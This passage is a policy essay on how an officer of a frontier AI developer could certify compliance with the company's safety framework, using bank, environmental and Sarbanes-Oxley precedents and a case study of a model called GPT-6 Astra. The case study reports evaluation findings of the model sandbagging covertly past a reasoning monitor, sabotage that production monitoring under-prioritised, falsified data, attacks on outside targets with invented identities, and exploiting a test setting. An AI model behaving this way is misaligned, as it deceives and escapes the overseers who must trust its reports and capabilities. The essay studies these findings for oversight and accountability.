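Some of the New York design would apply to AI developers with little change. A developer's chief executive and head of safety could both sign, for much the same reasons that a bank's chief executive and CISO do. The developer could keep the evidence for five years without publishing it, which would matter for evaluations that describe how to make a weapon.

The acknowledgment of noncompliance would be even more useful, but it would need rethinking. A bank files it about the previous year and keeps operating while it fixes the problems, whereas an AI developer would file it about a model it had not yet released. If the fixes were scheduled to finish after the release date, the developer would in effect be announcing that it planned to deploy the model with a known material gap.

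A law could forbid deployment until the developer repaired the gap it had acknowledged, but then acknowledging a gap would mean not releasing the model, and companies under commercial pressure would have a strong reason to call every gap immaterial. It could instead allow deployment after disclosure, which would encourage honesty but might allow the release of a dangerous model. As a compromise, the law could sort the commitments in advance, so that a missing safeguard against biological misuse would stop the release but a late report to a committee would not. New York has not had to make this choice, because its filing does not determine whether a bank may operate.

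A developer that discovers a missed evaluation in the week before release can postpone the release, run the evaluation and then sign, whereas a bank certifying its compliance for the previous year cannot go back and fix a lapse. If a law required the certificate before each deployment, developers would therefore need to file an acknowledgment of noncompliance less often than banks do in New York. They would need it mainly for failures that a delay cannot undo, such as missing an evaluation that the framework required at an earlier stage of training.

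The other large difference is that DFS wrote Part 500, while frontier AI developers write their own frameworks. Part 500 has numbered sections, so a firm can state precisely which ones it missed, and DFS can compare firms' answers. Frontier AI frameworks are mostly continuous prose and differ between developers. Before an officer could file anything like New York's acknowledgment, the developer would have to turn its framework into a numbered list of commitments, and somebody outside the company would need to check that the list was complete.

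A bank also cannot bring itself into compliance by amending Part 500. It does set some of its own standards, which makes its position closer to an AI developer's, because Part 500 requires each firm to assess its risks and base its cybersecurity programme on the assessment. But DFS can reject the assessment itself. It alleged that the money transmitter's annual assessment did not sufficiently consider the company's particular risks, and that its programme was inadequate as a result. The company could not have defended itself by showing that it had followed its own plan. New York's certificate therefore covers the adequacy of a firm's plan to some extent, whereas a certificate of compliance with a frontier AI framework would not.

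DFS's new role under the RAISE Act makes this record relevant to AI developers, but it does not extend Part 500's certificate requirement to them. The attorney general, not DFS, would sue a developer that broke its own framework or made a materially false statement about its compliance. The Act, like California's law, also requires compliance without the qualifier "material", so the banks' wording would not certify what the Act requires.

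The new office might still be able to ask for something similar. The Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the office, containing "all the information required by the office". An official used to Part 500 might add a question about compliance. A developer could reply that the Act's own list consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and that a certificate signed by an officer is a different kind of document. The timing would also be poor, because developers renew the statement every two years, or when a model's ownership or the information in the statement changes, and they could release several models in between.

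## What must be checked before anyone signs?

Before an officer can sign, the developer has to turn its framework into a checklist and find evidence for each item. The work has five steps:

1. Fix the exact version of the model and the exact version of the framework.
2. Split the framework into separate obligations, and mark the ones that apply before release.
3. Attach evidence to each obligation.
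4. Record every exception and decide whether it is material.
5. Check again if the model or its safeguards change before launch.

The developer will have to do most of the checking itself. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues against California's law, saying it has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues view the law more favorably in *Trust but Verify* (2026), but they also conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

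GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good test case. No law required an officer to certify it, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and detailed. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so its release had to meet stricter conditions than earlier ones.

### Fixing the versions

The record has to identify the checkpoint (the saved state of the model at a given point in training), the safeguards around it and the people who can use it. A reader of the certificate could not tell from the name "GPT-6 Astra" alone which version the officer meant. Before the launch, OpenAI said that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be available only to a group of testers, and that defenders would get wider access later. OpenAI can also make the model more conservative for users it flags as high-risk. A test of the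 more restricted version would reveal little about the one the testers received.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the general release, has extra safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An officer could use one set of capability tests for both if the tests ran without the extra safeguards, but would need separate evidence about each version's mitigations.

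OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework, the one that counts under Californian law, on 28 May 2026. The public copy can lag behind the version in force, so an officer signing in September would have to ask the legal team which version applied.

The officer would also have to translate between OpenAI's two frameworks, because the system card reports its conclusions as Preparedness Framework levels. In the OpenAI governance framework, the top tier for cyber offence, Tier 3, has nearly the same definition as Critical, and Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons corresponds to High. Loss of control also has three tiers, but it is harder to translate because the nearest category with a level in the card, AI self-improvement, covers only part of it.

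### Splitting the framework into obligations

A single sentence can contain several obligations. In one sentence, OpenAI commits to document why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, to include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold, and to draw on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts, "as available and appropriate". A checklist should list each obligation separately. Otherwise an officer might confirm that the document exists without noticing that it omits the conditions.

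The checklist should also use the framework's exact words. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects a misquotation of one of the company's own commitments. Anthropic had written that the commitment covered "all future models" above a certain capability, when it covered only "all future frontier models". The commitment came from an earlier model card, so an officer would also have to decide whether commitments made outside the framework belong on the checklist.

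OpenAI must meet most of its assessment commitments before release. Others come later, such as deciding at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. Protecting the model weights is a continuing duty, and the evidence has to cover the whole period, so a log of everyone who has had access to them is better than a screenshot of today's settings.

A more important difference is between obligations to do something and obligations to achieve something. "Run test Y" is an obligation to do something, and an officer can check it from the records. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further mitigations "sufficiently minimize risk". This is an obligation to achieve something, and an officer cannot confirm from any log that the company met it.

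A year without a catastrophe would not prove that OpenAI had reduced the risk enough, because catastrophes should be rare even when safeguards are poor. An attack might also succeed against safeguards that were reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The officer therefore needs a judgement that the responsible people recorded before release, because without one, the claim that the risk was sufficiently reduced is only the signer's opinion.

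A useful record would include the date, the names of the people who decided, the evidence they saw, any objections and what would change their minds. A statement in the system card may be an example of this last item. OpenAI reports there that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model's good behaviour generalises. If staff have written that limit down, a later officer can check whether a new model has crossed it.

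The main kinds of commitment need different evidence:

| Kind of commitment | Example from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Do something before release | Run evaluations against performance levels set in advance | Dated test plan, logs of each run, results beside the thresholds |
| Keep something in place | Encrypt unreleased weights and control access to them | Access logs and security reviews for the whole period |
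| Achieve something | Bring remaining risk to an acceptable level | Dated judgement by the responsible people, with reasons and objections |
| Act if something happens | Update the model report if the basis for accepting the risk is materially undermined | Record that somebody looked for the trigger, and what they found |
| Permission to act | "May" seek input from outside experts | None, though the certificate must describe any such input accurately |

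An officer certifying compliance at Anthropic would check a different list of risks from one at OpenAI. Anthropic says that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic lists sabotage as its own risk, while OpenAI deals with similar behaviour under loss of control and has a separate category for harmful manipulation. The method would carry over, because both companies evaluate a model's capabilities in each area by tiers. Anthropic's framework also sets out its approach to mitigations and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), its response to safety incidents.

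### Assessments

The officer should ask whether staff ran every required test, used a version close enough to the one being released, tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and compared the results with the thresholds. These checks matter most where the developer concluded that a model had not reached a threshold, because half-hearted testing makes a model look less capable than it is.

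The cybersecurity tests of Astra need less scrutiny than the others because OpenAI classified the model as Critical, the highest level. Some of the evidence had flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects that the model partly remembered old vulnerabilities. In another test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual security features. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Errors like these make a model look more dangerous than it is, and so lead to stricter safeguards.

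An officer should look harder at OpenAI's findings that Astra had not reached Critical for biological and chemical weapons or High for AI self-improvement.

The way a developer scores refusals can determine whether a model reaches a capability threshold. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.33% correctly, below the 80% threshold. But it had refused many of them, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. With this adjustment, Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, and OpenAI treated it as High. An officer would want to know that staff made the same adjustment wherever the test plan called for it.

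For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions, which refuse few requests. It relied on four tests, three of them new. In one, the model had to predict how well three bat coronaviruses could enter cells through receptor proteins from 35 mammals. The best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Astra came closer on a test about packaging modified viruses, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, but it scored below the threshold on all four tests.

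OpenAI commits in its governance framework to compare results with performance levels set in advance. The system card describes the new thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, and OpenAI based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI had started to replace the older tests before it began testing Astra, but that does not establish when it chose the thresholds. An officer could settle this in minutes with a document that records the thresholds and is dated before Astra's first score. Without one, OpenAI may still have chosen the thresholds honestly, but the officer could not show it.

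Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a test can run without error and still measure the wrong thing. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some earlier checkpoints worked out the number from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true".

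A harder problem is that Astra can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without getting caught. When OpenAI instructed it to sandbag on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning detected less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

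Astra did this under instruction, which is not evidence that it held back in the biology tests. But a score below the threshold is weaker evidence about a model with this ability than about an older one. The file should explain why staff believed the model was trying, perhaps by comparing its scores with those of earlier checkpoints or with its performance on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

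Reasonable people could use the same results to put Astra in either Tier 1 or Tier 2 for loss of control. In the governance framework, a Tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks, and can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its reasoning. Astra often evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning. But when told to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems, it almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also saw its actions. The officer would need a recorded decision on the tier, or a recorded reason why tiers that OpenAI calls exploratory didn't need one.

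The officer must also check how closely the tested versions match the released one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, had a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two configurations with safeguards. All of these may have been suitable, but the officer needs a list that links each test to its checkpoint and explains what changed afterwards.

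Sometimes a developer relies on its assessment of another model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Relying on that assessment is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but the evidence file for Opus 5 then has to include both the Fable 5 assessment and the comparison of the two models. Any gap in the earlier assessment also carries over to Opus 5.

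Finally, the numbers may be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because staff had misconfigured the tests. Those questions do not concern catastrophic risk, but the same mistake could occur in a test that does. Before anyone signs, it would be worth having someone outside the testing team rerun a few of the tests behind each negative finding.

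### Mitigations

An officer should know whether a safeguard described in a document has only been designed, is working software, or has stopped an attack in a test.

Many of the tests in the Astra card were run on the model without the safeguards that it has in use. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) this way, and explains that they measure only one layer of protection. They test refusals demandingly, but provide no evidence that the other layers, such as classifiers that block harmful requests, were running on 3 September.

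To confirm that each safeguard works on every interface customers use to reach the model, someone could send a request that should trigger it through each interface and keep the logs. The requests can be harmless, as long as the safeguard treats them as dangerous. The check is routine and quick, and it would catch cases where a company moves to a new system without carrying over a safeguard.

Testing whether a safeguard works is more difficult. OpenAI says it monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, such as running code or browsing, for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what users and the company intend. In one evaluation, it told the model to secretly sabotage OpenAI's services, which were reconstructed in an isolated environment, while doing ordinary programming. The production monitoring system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security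 team immediately.

An officer could therefore truthfully certify that monitoring was in place, but not that it would raise an alarm every time. Whether this breaches the framework depends on what OpenAI promised. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to "appropriate" mitigations but sets no detection rate, so the result is one factor in judging the remaining risk. If OpenAI had promised to detect, say, 95% of severe attempts, the same result would either meet that threshold or miss it.

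OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report on Astra and published a summary, leaving out details that might help attackers. The officer can read the full version. For each threat the report covers, the officer should be able to find a safeguard, a test of that safeguard and the name of someone who judged the result good enough.

### Third-party evaluations

OpenAI used several outside evaluators for Astra, although its governance framework did not require any. The officer has to make sure that any description of their work is fair, and so needs to know what access the evaluators had, how long they had it, what they found and how the company responded.

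An officer who wrote "Apollo tested the model and found very little deception" would be making a true but misleading statement. It would leave out Apollo's most important conclusion, that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra also mentioned in about half the samples that it might be in a test.

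Outside and internal tests may also give different results. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut through systems that Astra had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a similar test in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulations. Its methods included writing malicious code for open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 simulations.

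One possible explanation is that Astra often considered whether the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. The institute does not know how much this affected the model's behaviour and is running further experiments. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test provides little evidence about other situations. Before signing, an officer should see evidence that the people who approved the release knew about both results, and a note of their reasons for going ahead.

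On cybersecurity, OpenAI was more cautious than its evaluator's results might have required. Irregular, a security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still classified Astra as Critical, partly because of its own browser and operating system tests. Here the officer needs only to confirm that staff considered the difference between Irregular's results and OpenAI's classification.

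SecureBio's results matter more for the certificate because they bear on the biology team's finding that Astra was below Critical. A helpful-only version of Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading screening, though SecureBio's experts questioned how efficient and reliable the method would be. The officer should check whether the biology team considered this answer when it made its finding.

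Evaluators can also run out of time. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how easy Astra is to monitor when it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools. The U.S. House bill would require a licensed verification organisation to describe any material limit on its scope, access or information. A certificate could include the same information for every outside test it mentions.

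### Weights, internal use and the release decision

OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logging as protections for unreleased weights. It also has security certifications and outside audits. The certifications and audits are useful evidence, but each covers only certain systems over a certain period. An audit that ended in spring may not cover the servers that held Astra in August.

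The framework also says that OpenAI runs models in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with outgoing connections restricted by default. The company tightened its controls on training and evaluation after the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier OpenAI models acted without authorisation while attempting difficult hacking problems. The incident does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its framework, because the required controls may have been in place and failed. An officer should still record it as a possible exception and find out which controls were running at the time.

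The dates of any internal use need checking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even for internal use. OpenAI says in the system card that it paused any work that lacked the new safeguards until staff could bring it into compliance.

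Some work therefore lacked the safeguards at some point. An officer might have nothing to report if staff paused it within hours of the decision, but would have an exception to record if some of it ran for another week. The officer could tell which happened from a list of the affected work with the time of each pause and restart. Whether there is an exception might also depend on the framework, since the governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

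Developers give the government some of this information privately. Anthropic wrote that the California bill would have companies confidentially disclose summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An officer should check that those summaries agree with the certificate.

The last document to check is the release decision. OpenAI reports that the internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient for Astra's public launch. The officer should find both the recommendation and the finding in writing, dated before the release, along with the justification. If the leadership attached conditions, such as a limit on who could use the cyber capabilities, the officer should check each of those too.

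### Exceptions and late changes

Staff should write down every departure from the framework, however small, before anybody asks whether it is material. Each entry should quote the obligation and record what happened, when staff discovered it, what effect it might have had and whether they have fixed it. Someone other than the person responsible for the lapse should then decide whether it is material. Staff should keep even the trivial entries because they can reveal patterns when read together. For example, five slightly late reports from one team may point to a problem that would not be visible from any single entry.

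The evidence covers a particular model with particular safeguards, so the company should stop changing both before the officer signs. If that is impossible, it needs a rule for which tests to repeat after a change. Further training could affect the results of any capability test, whereas a change to a classifier might require retesting only that classifier. OpenAI allows for "lighter-touch" evaluations when it updates a model, and a company could use these to check quickly whether it needs to repeat the full set.

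Documents can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, repeats the card's opening almost word for word but lacks a sentence, now in the card, about how a model's awareness of testing limits the alignment results. Days after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added links to the model's sabotage risk report. An officer should keep a copy of everything as it stood at signing, and check whether any document that appeared later was due earlier.

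Some changes call for a new certificate. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The weights may be the same, but an agent that works continuously has more opportunity to do harm before anyone notices than one that stops after each task. Under the House bill, a new feature like this could count as a substantial modification. A certificate that an officer signed for Astra on 3 September should not cover dots unless someone had tested them by then.

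### Astra on the public record

Most public information about Astra comes from OpenAI, including the summaries of outside evaluators' findings. In the table below, "confirms" therefore means only that OpenAI has said so publicly.

| Item | What the public record confirms | What only insiders could confirm | What the framework leaves too vague to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with staged access to its advanced cyber capabilities | Which checkpoint and safeguard settings each product used that day | How far the Preparedness Framework adds to the governance framework's duties |
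| Cyber assessment | Astra reached Critical | Full logs and configurations | Little, since Astra is already in the top tier |
| Biological assessment | Astra reached High but not Critical, with scores and thresholds | Whether OpenAI set the new thresholds before it saw Astra's scores | How much the "holistic judgment" can depart from the test results |
| Loss of control | Astra can evade some monitors when instructed | The reasoning behind any decision about its tier | How often a model must succeed to "reliably" evade detection |
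| Mitigations | OpenAI says it monitors all external use with tools | Whether every safeguard was running on every interface | When mitigations "sufficiently minimize risk" |
| Third-party evaluations | Who tested Astra, their main findings and some limits on their work | When decision-makers saw the findings and what they changed | When OpenAI should use outsiders at all |
| Weights | OpenAI says it encrypts checkpoints and has tightened access | Access logs and any failures of the controls | Which security measures count as "appropriate" |
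| Internal use | OpenAI paused work that lacked the new safeguards | How long any such work ran first | Which internal uses the governance framework covers |
| Release decision | The leadership found the safeguards sufficient | The full justification, objections and conditions | What level of risk is "acceptable" |

An officer with enough time and authority could resolve most of the items in the third column. The last column is harder because more access would not settle what "reliably" means. The company could write down its interpretation before testing begins, for example that a model reliably evades detection if it succeeds in more than half of its attempts against two different monitors. If the company chooses an interpretation after seeing the results, it will be tempted to pick one under which the model passes. If it has no interpretation, the officer could leave that commitment out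 of the certificate and say so.

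## What must the signer know, and whom may they rely on?

A chief executive could read the whole evidence file for a model like Astra and still be unable to rerun its virology tests or judge whether the staff had designed them well. If the law required this knowledge, nobody at the top of a large developer could sign. American regulators have faced the same problem with factories and listed companies, and they mostly let a senior officer rely on other people as long as the officer has questioned them properly.

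### From first-hand knowledge to reasonable inquiry

The strictest standard is personal knowledge, which means the signer did or saw what they are certifying. In 1986, a carmakers' trade association asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to add "to the best of my knowledge and belief" to the form for shipments of hazardous waste. EPA (1986) refused, because the person who signs that form should know first-hand what it lists. For permit applications, the signer has to be fairly senior and may lack first-hand knowledge, so EPA lets them rely on what they learn by asking the staff who gathered the information.

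At an AI company, the engineer who ran an evaluation can certify from personal knowledge which checkpoint it used. The chief executive can certify much less from personal knowledge, perhaps only that they read the safety group's recommendation and approved the release.

Large sources of air pollution need operating permits under the Clean Air Act. The rule in eCFR's *Permit applications* requires a "responsible official" to certify that every application, report and compliance certificate is true, accurate and complete, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". An official who believed the contents but had asked nobody about them could not honestly sign.

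The rule does not define reasonable inquiry, but it requires information that makes an inquiry easier. The company must list the requirements that apply, describe the methods it used to determine compliance, and give a schedule for fixing any failure to comply. EPA's *Certification of Truth, Accuracy, and Completeness by Responsible Official* instructs the official to sign after reviewing the completed forms. An official who does so will at least know how the staff reached their conclusions.

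The certificate for water pollution permits, in eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, is more explicit about whom the signer may rely on. The signer certifies that staff prepared the documents under a system designed to ensure that qualified people gather and evaluate the information properly, and must have questioned the people who manage that system or who gathered the information. This is probably the best model for AI, because a chief executive who cannot check a virology result can still find out whether virologists designed the test and whether a bad result would have reached the top of the company.

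A plant manager can also sign a water permit application, but only if they are authorized to make management decisions, including recommending major investments, and can ensure that the necessary systems exist. By the same reasoning, a head of safety who could not delay a launch would be a poor choice of signer.

A signer can also rely on an outside audit. J. J. Keller's *What are the certification requirements* (2025) reproduces a hazardous waste rule under which the signer must personally examine the audit report and question the people responsible for it. An AI officer could do the same with the annual compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the auditor timely access to the developer's records, systems and personnel, so the officer would have good reason to rely on the audit for the period up to the date it ended.

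### The Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report. They also state that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that its financial information fairly presents the company's condition in all material respects.

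The rest of the certificate covers internal controls, the procedures that catch errors and get information to the right people. The officers accept responsibility for these controls. They state that they designed the controls so that others in the company tell them material information, and that they evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

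The words "based on the officer's knowledge" qualify the statements about the accounts but not those about the controls. An executive may truthfully say that nobody told them a figure was false, but they have also certified a system meant to ensure that someone would tell them.

An AI certificate could be divided in the same way. The officer would certify, to the best of their knowledge, that the company had materially complied with its framework, and would certify, without that qualifier, that they had set up and recently tested a way for unresolved safety findings to reach them. The clause on fraud is also worth borrowing, because if an evaluator falsified even one unimportant score, the officer could no longer trust that evaluator's other results.

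Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years if the officer certifies wilfully. Both offences require knowledge, so an officer who was merely careless has not committed either.

In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the former chief executive and former chief financial officer of Basin Water of sham transactions. The trial judge ruled that the two had complied with the SEC rule that implements section 302 because they had signed the required certificates, even if the certificates were false. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. According to the business publication CFO, it held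 that "a mere signature is not enough for compliance" and that officers need a sufficient basis for believing the certificate is accurate.

Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* notes that the majority declined to decide what state of mind a violation requires. Judge Bea, who wrote separately, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. The ruling therefore settles that signing an empty form is not enough, but leaves open whether an officer is liable for an honest, careless error.

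### Chains of sub-certificates

Many listed companies give the chief executive a basis for signing by first collecting sub-certificates, which are signed internal statements from subordinates. For example, the controller of each division might certify its figures, and the head of sales might certify that there are no secret side agreements with customers. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require sub-certificates, but the executive can cite them if a figure turns out to be wrong.

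At an AI developer, the biology lead could certify which tests the team ran and on which checkpoint. The security chief could certify the controls on the weights, and the engineer who launched the product could certify that the safeguards were running on every interface. Each should certify only what they know first-hand and attach any exceptions in their own words. A form that offers only "compliant" or "not compliant" encourages people to leave out their doubts.

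The risk of error grows with each sub-certificate the chief executive relies on. Suppose the executive's certificate is true only if ten sub-certificates are, each has a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is then only about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). In practice the errors would not be independent, because a rushed launch affects every team at once. Even so, the executive would probably learn more by tracing two or three of the statements back to the original logs than by collecting ten more signatures.

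Subordinates may also sign casually because they expect someone more senior to take the blame. J. J. Keller's *Submitting information to EPA under this part* (2026) quotes an engine-testing rule that addresses this by making anyone who gives information to another person for submission to EPA responsible for it as if they had submitted it themselves. If an AI law had a similar rule, employees would be responsible under the law, and not only to their managers, for the information in their sub-certificates.

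### Did officer certification change anything?

The evidence from finance is mixed. In June 2002, shortly before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the top officers of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, most of them by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found essentially no stock market reaction, either to companies that certified on time or to those that did not. Investors may have already known which companies had doubtful accounts, or they may have considered the signatures uninformative.

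By contrast, *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that the shares of 42 bank holding companies subject to the same order earned unusually high returns around certification. This could be because outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so a sworn statement is worth more to them. Frontier AI developers are at least as hard to judge from outside, which is a reason to expect some benefit from certification, though 42 banks in one summer is weak evidence.

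*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined data on American companies from 1987 to 2005. Managers' use of accounting estimates to flatter profits rose until 2002 and then fell, while they made more use of real business decisions for the same purpose, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. An AI developer might similarly take more care over whatever its certificate covered and more risk elsewhere, for instance in internal use before deployment.

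None of these studies isolates the effect of the signature. Sarbanes-Oxley became law between the SEC's order and the August deadline, so share prices that summer also reflected news about the Act. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and required companies to assess their internal controls. Any of these changes, or the fear that followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, could have affected how companies reported.

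### Mistakes, carelessness and knowledge

If an officer certifies that every required test used the release version of a model, but one used an older checkpoint, the officer's responsibility for the false statement depends on how the error happened.

The officer made an honest mistake if they asked the right people and saw a convincing but incorrect log. They were negligent if they never thought to ask about checkpoints but a careful officer would have. They were reckless if they knew the team had changed checkpoints at the last minute, realised there was a serious chance that the tests no longer matched the model, and signed anyway. If they had seen the mismatch in writing, they signed with knowledge.

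The main recent authority on these distinctions is the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). It concerned the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The Court explained that a person is deliberately ignorant if they are aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoid checking. An executive who told staff "don't put that in an email to me" might well fit this description.

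In the Court's account, people act with reckless disregard if they submit a claim while conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false. The law firm ArentFox Schiff still thinks the Court left the standard unclear (*Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger*). Christopher Babbitt, a lawyer who represents defendants in these cases, told Bloomberg Tax that having to allege conscious disregard could be "an insurmountable barrier" for people without inside knowledge of a company (*High Court False Claims Ruling Underscores Communication Is Key*). Outsiders would face the same problem with AI certificates. They might be able to show that a certificate was false, but would usually need internal records or a whistleblower to show what the signer believed.

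### When a commitment has two readings

SuperValu and Safeway, two retail pharmacy companies, ran discount programmes but reported their higher retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" charges. The plaintiffs presented evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were the usual ones and had tried to keep regulators from finding out. A lower court ruled for the companies anyway, because someone could reasonably have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail prices.

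The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and looked to what the companies believed when they submitted the claims. A company's honest mistake about an ambiguous phrase could still be a defence, but it was not enough that someone else might have made the same mistake. *Intervenors Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), a filing in another case, quotes the Court as saying that its focus was not on "post hoc interpretations" that might have made the claims accurate. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement* notes that the Court did not decide what "usual and customary" meant.

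Frontier AI frameworks contain similar phrases, such as OpenAI's "reliably evade detection". Suppose staff conclude in March that a model can reliably evade detection, the officer agrees, and the company certifies in April as if it cannot. In court, its lawyers argue that "reliably" could mean at least 99% of the time. On the reasoning in *SuperValu*, this argument would fail if nobody at the company had held that view in April. The argument would be much stronger if the company had adopted the 99% reading in good faith before testing and written it down.

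An AI developer is also in a weaker position than the pharmacies in one respect. It wrote the phrase, so it can hardly claim it had no way to find out what its own framework meant.

*SuperValu* would apply directly only if a false certificate led to a claim for government money, for example under a contract to supply a model to a federal agency. For other certificates its reasoning is a guide, but the AI laws are worded differently from the False Claims Act in important ways.

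### The good-faith exception

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. California's legislators added the exemption to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Good faith depends on what the speaker honestly believed, and reasonableness on whether a careful person would have said the same thing with the same information. If an officer sincerely trusted a summary that no careful person would have trusted, the exemption would not apply, because the officer met only the first condition.

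The exemption matters more in California, because the state bans materially false or misleading statements even if the developer did not know they were false. The ban therefore covers a sincere but careless statement, and the exemption does not protect it, so developers are in effect liable for negligence.

The FRONTIER Act bans inaccurate statements and false impressions in a transparency report only if the developer makes them "knowingly". A developer that honestly believed a false statement would therefore usually not need the good-faith exemption, however little it had checked. The exemption would rarely help a developer that knew its statement was false, since it could seldom claim good faith, but it might protect one that knowingly rounded or simplified a result to make it easier to understand. But the bill does not define "knowingly", and if a court read the word as broadly as the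 False Claims Act defines it, the ban would also cover reckless statements.

What counts as reasonable should depend on the warning signs and the stakes. An officer has more to ask about if they know that an outside evaluator and the company's own team reached conflicting results. A tight launch schedule is a weak excuse, because the developer usually sets the schedule and can postpone the release.

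### A finding that never reached the chief executive

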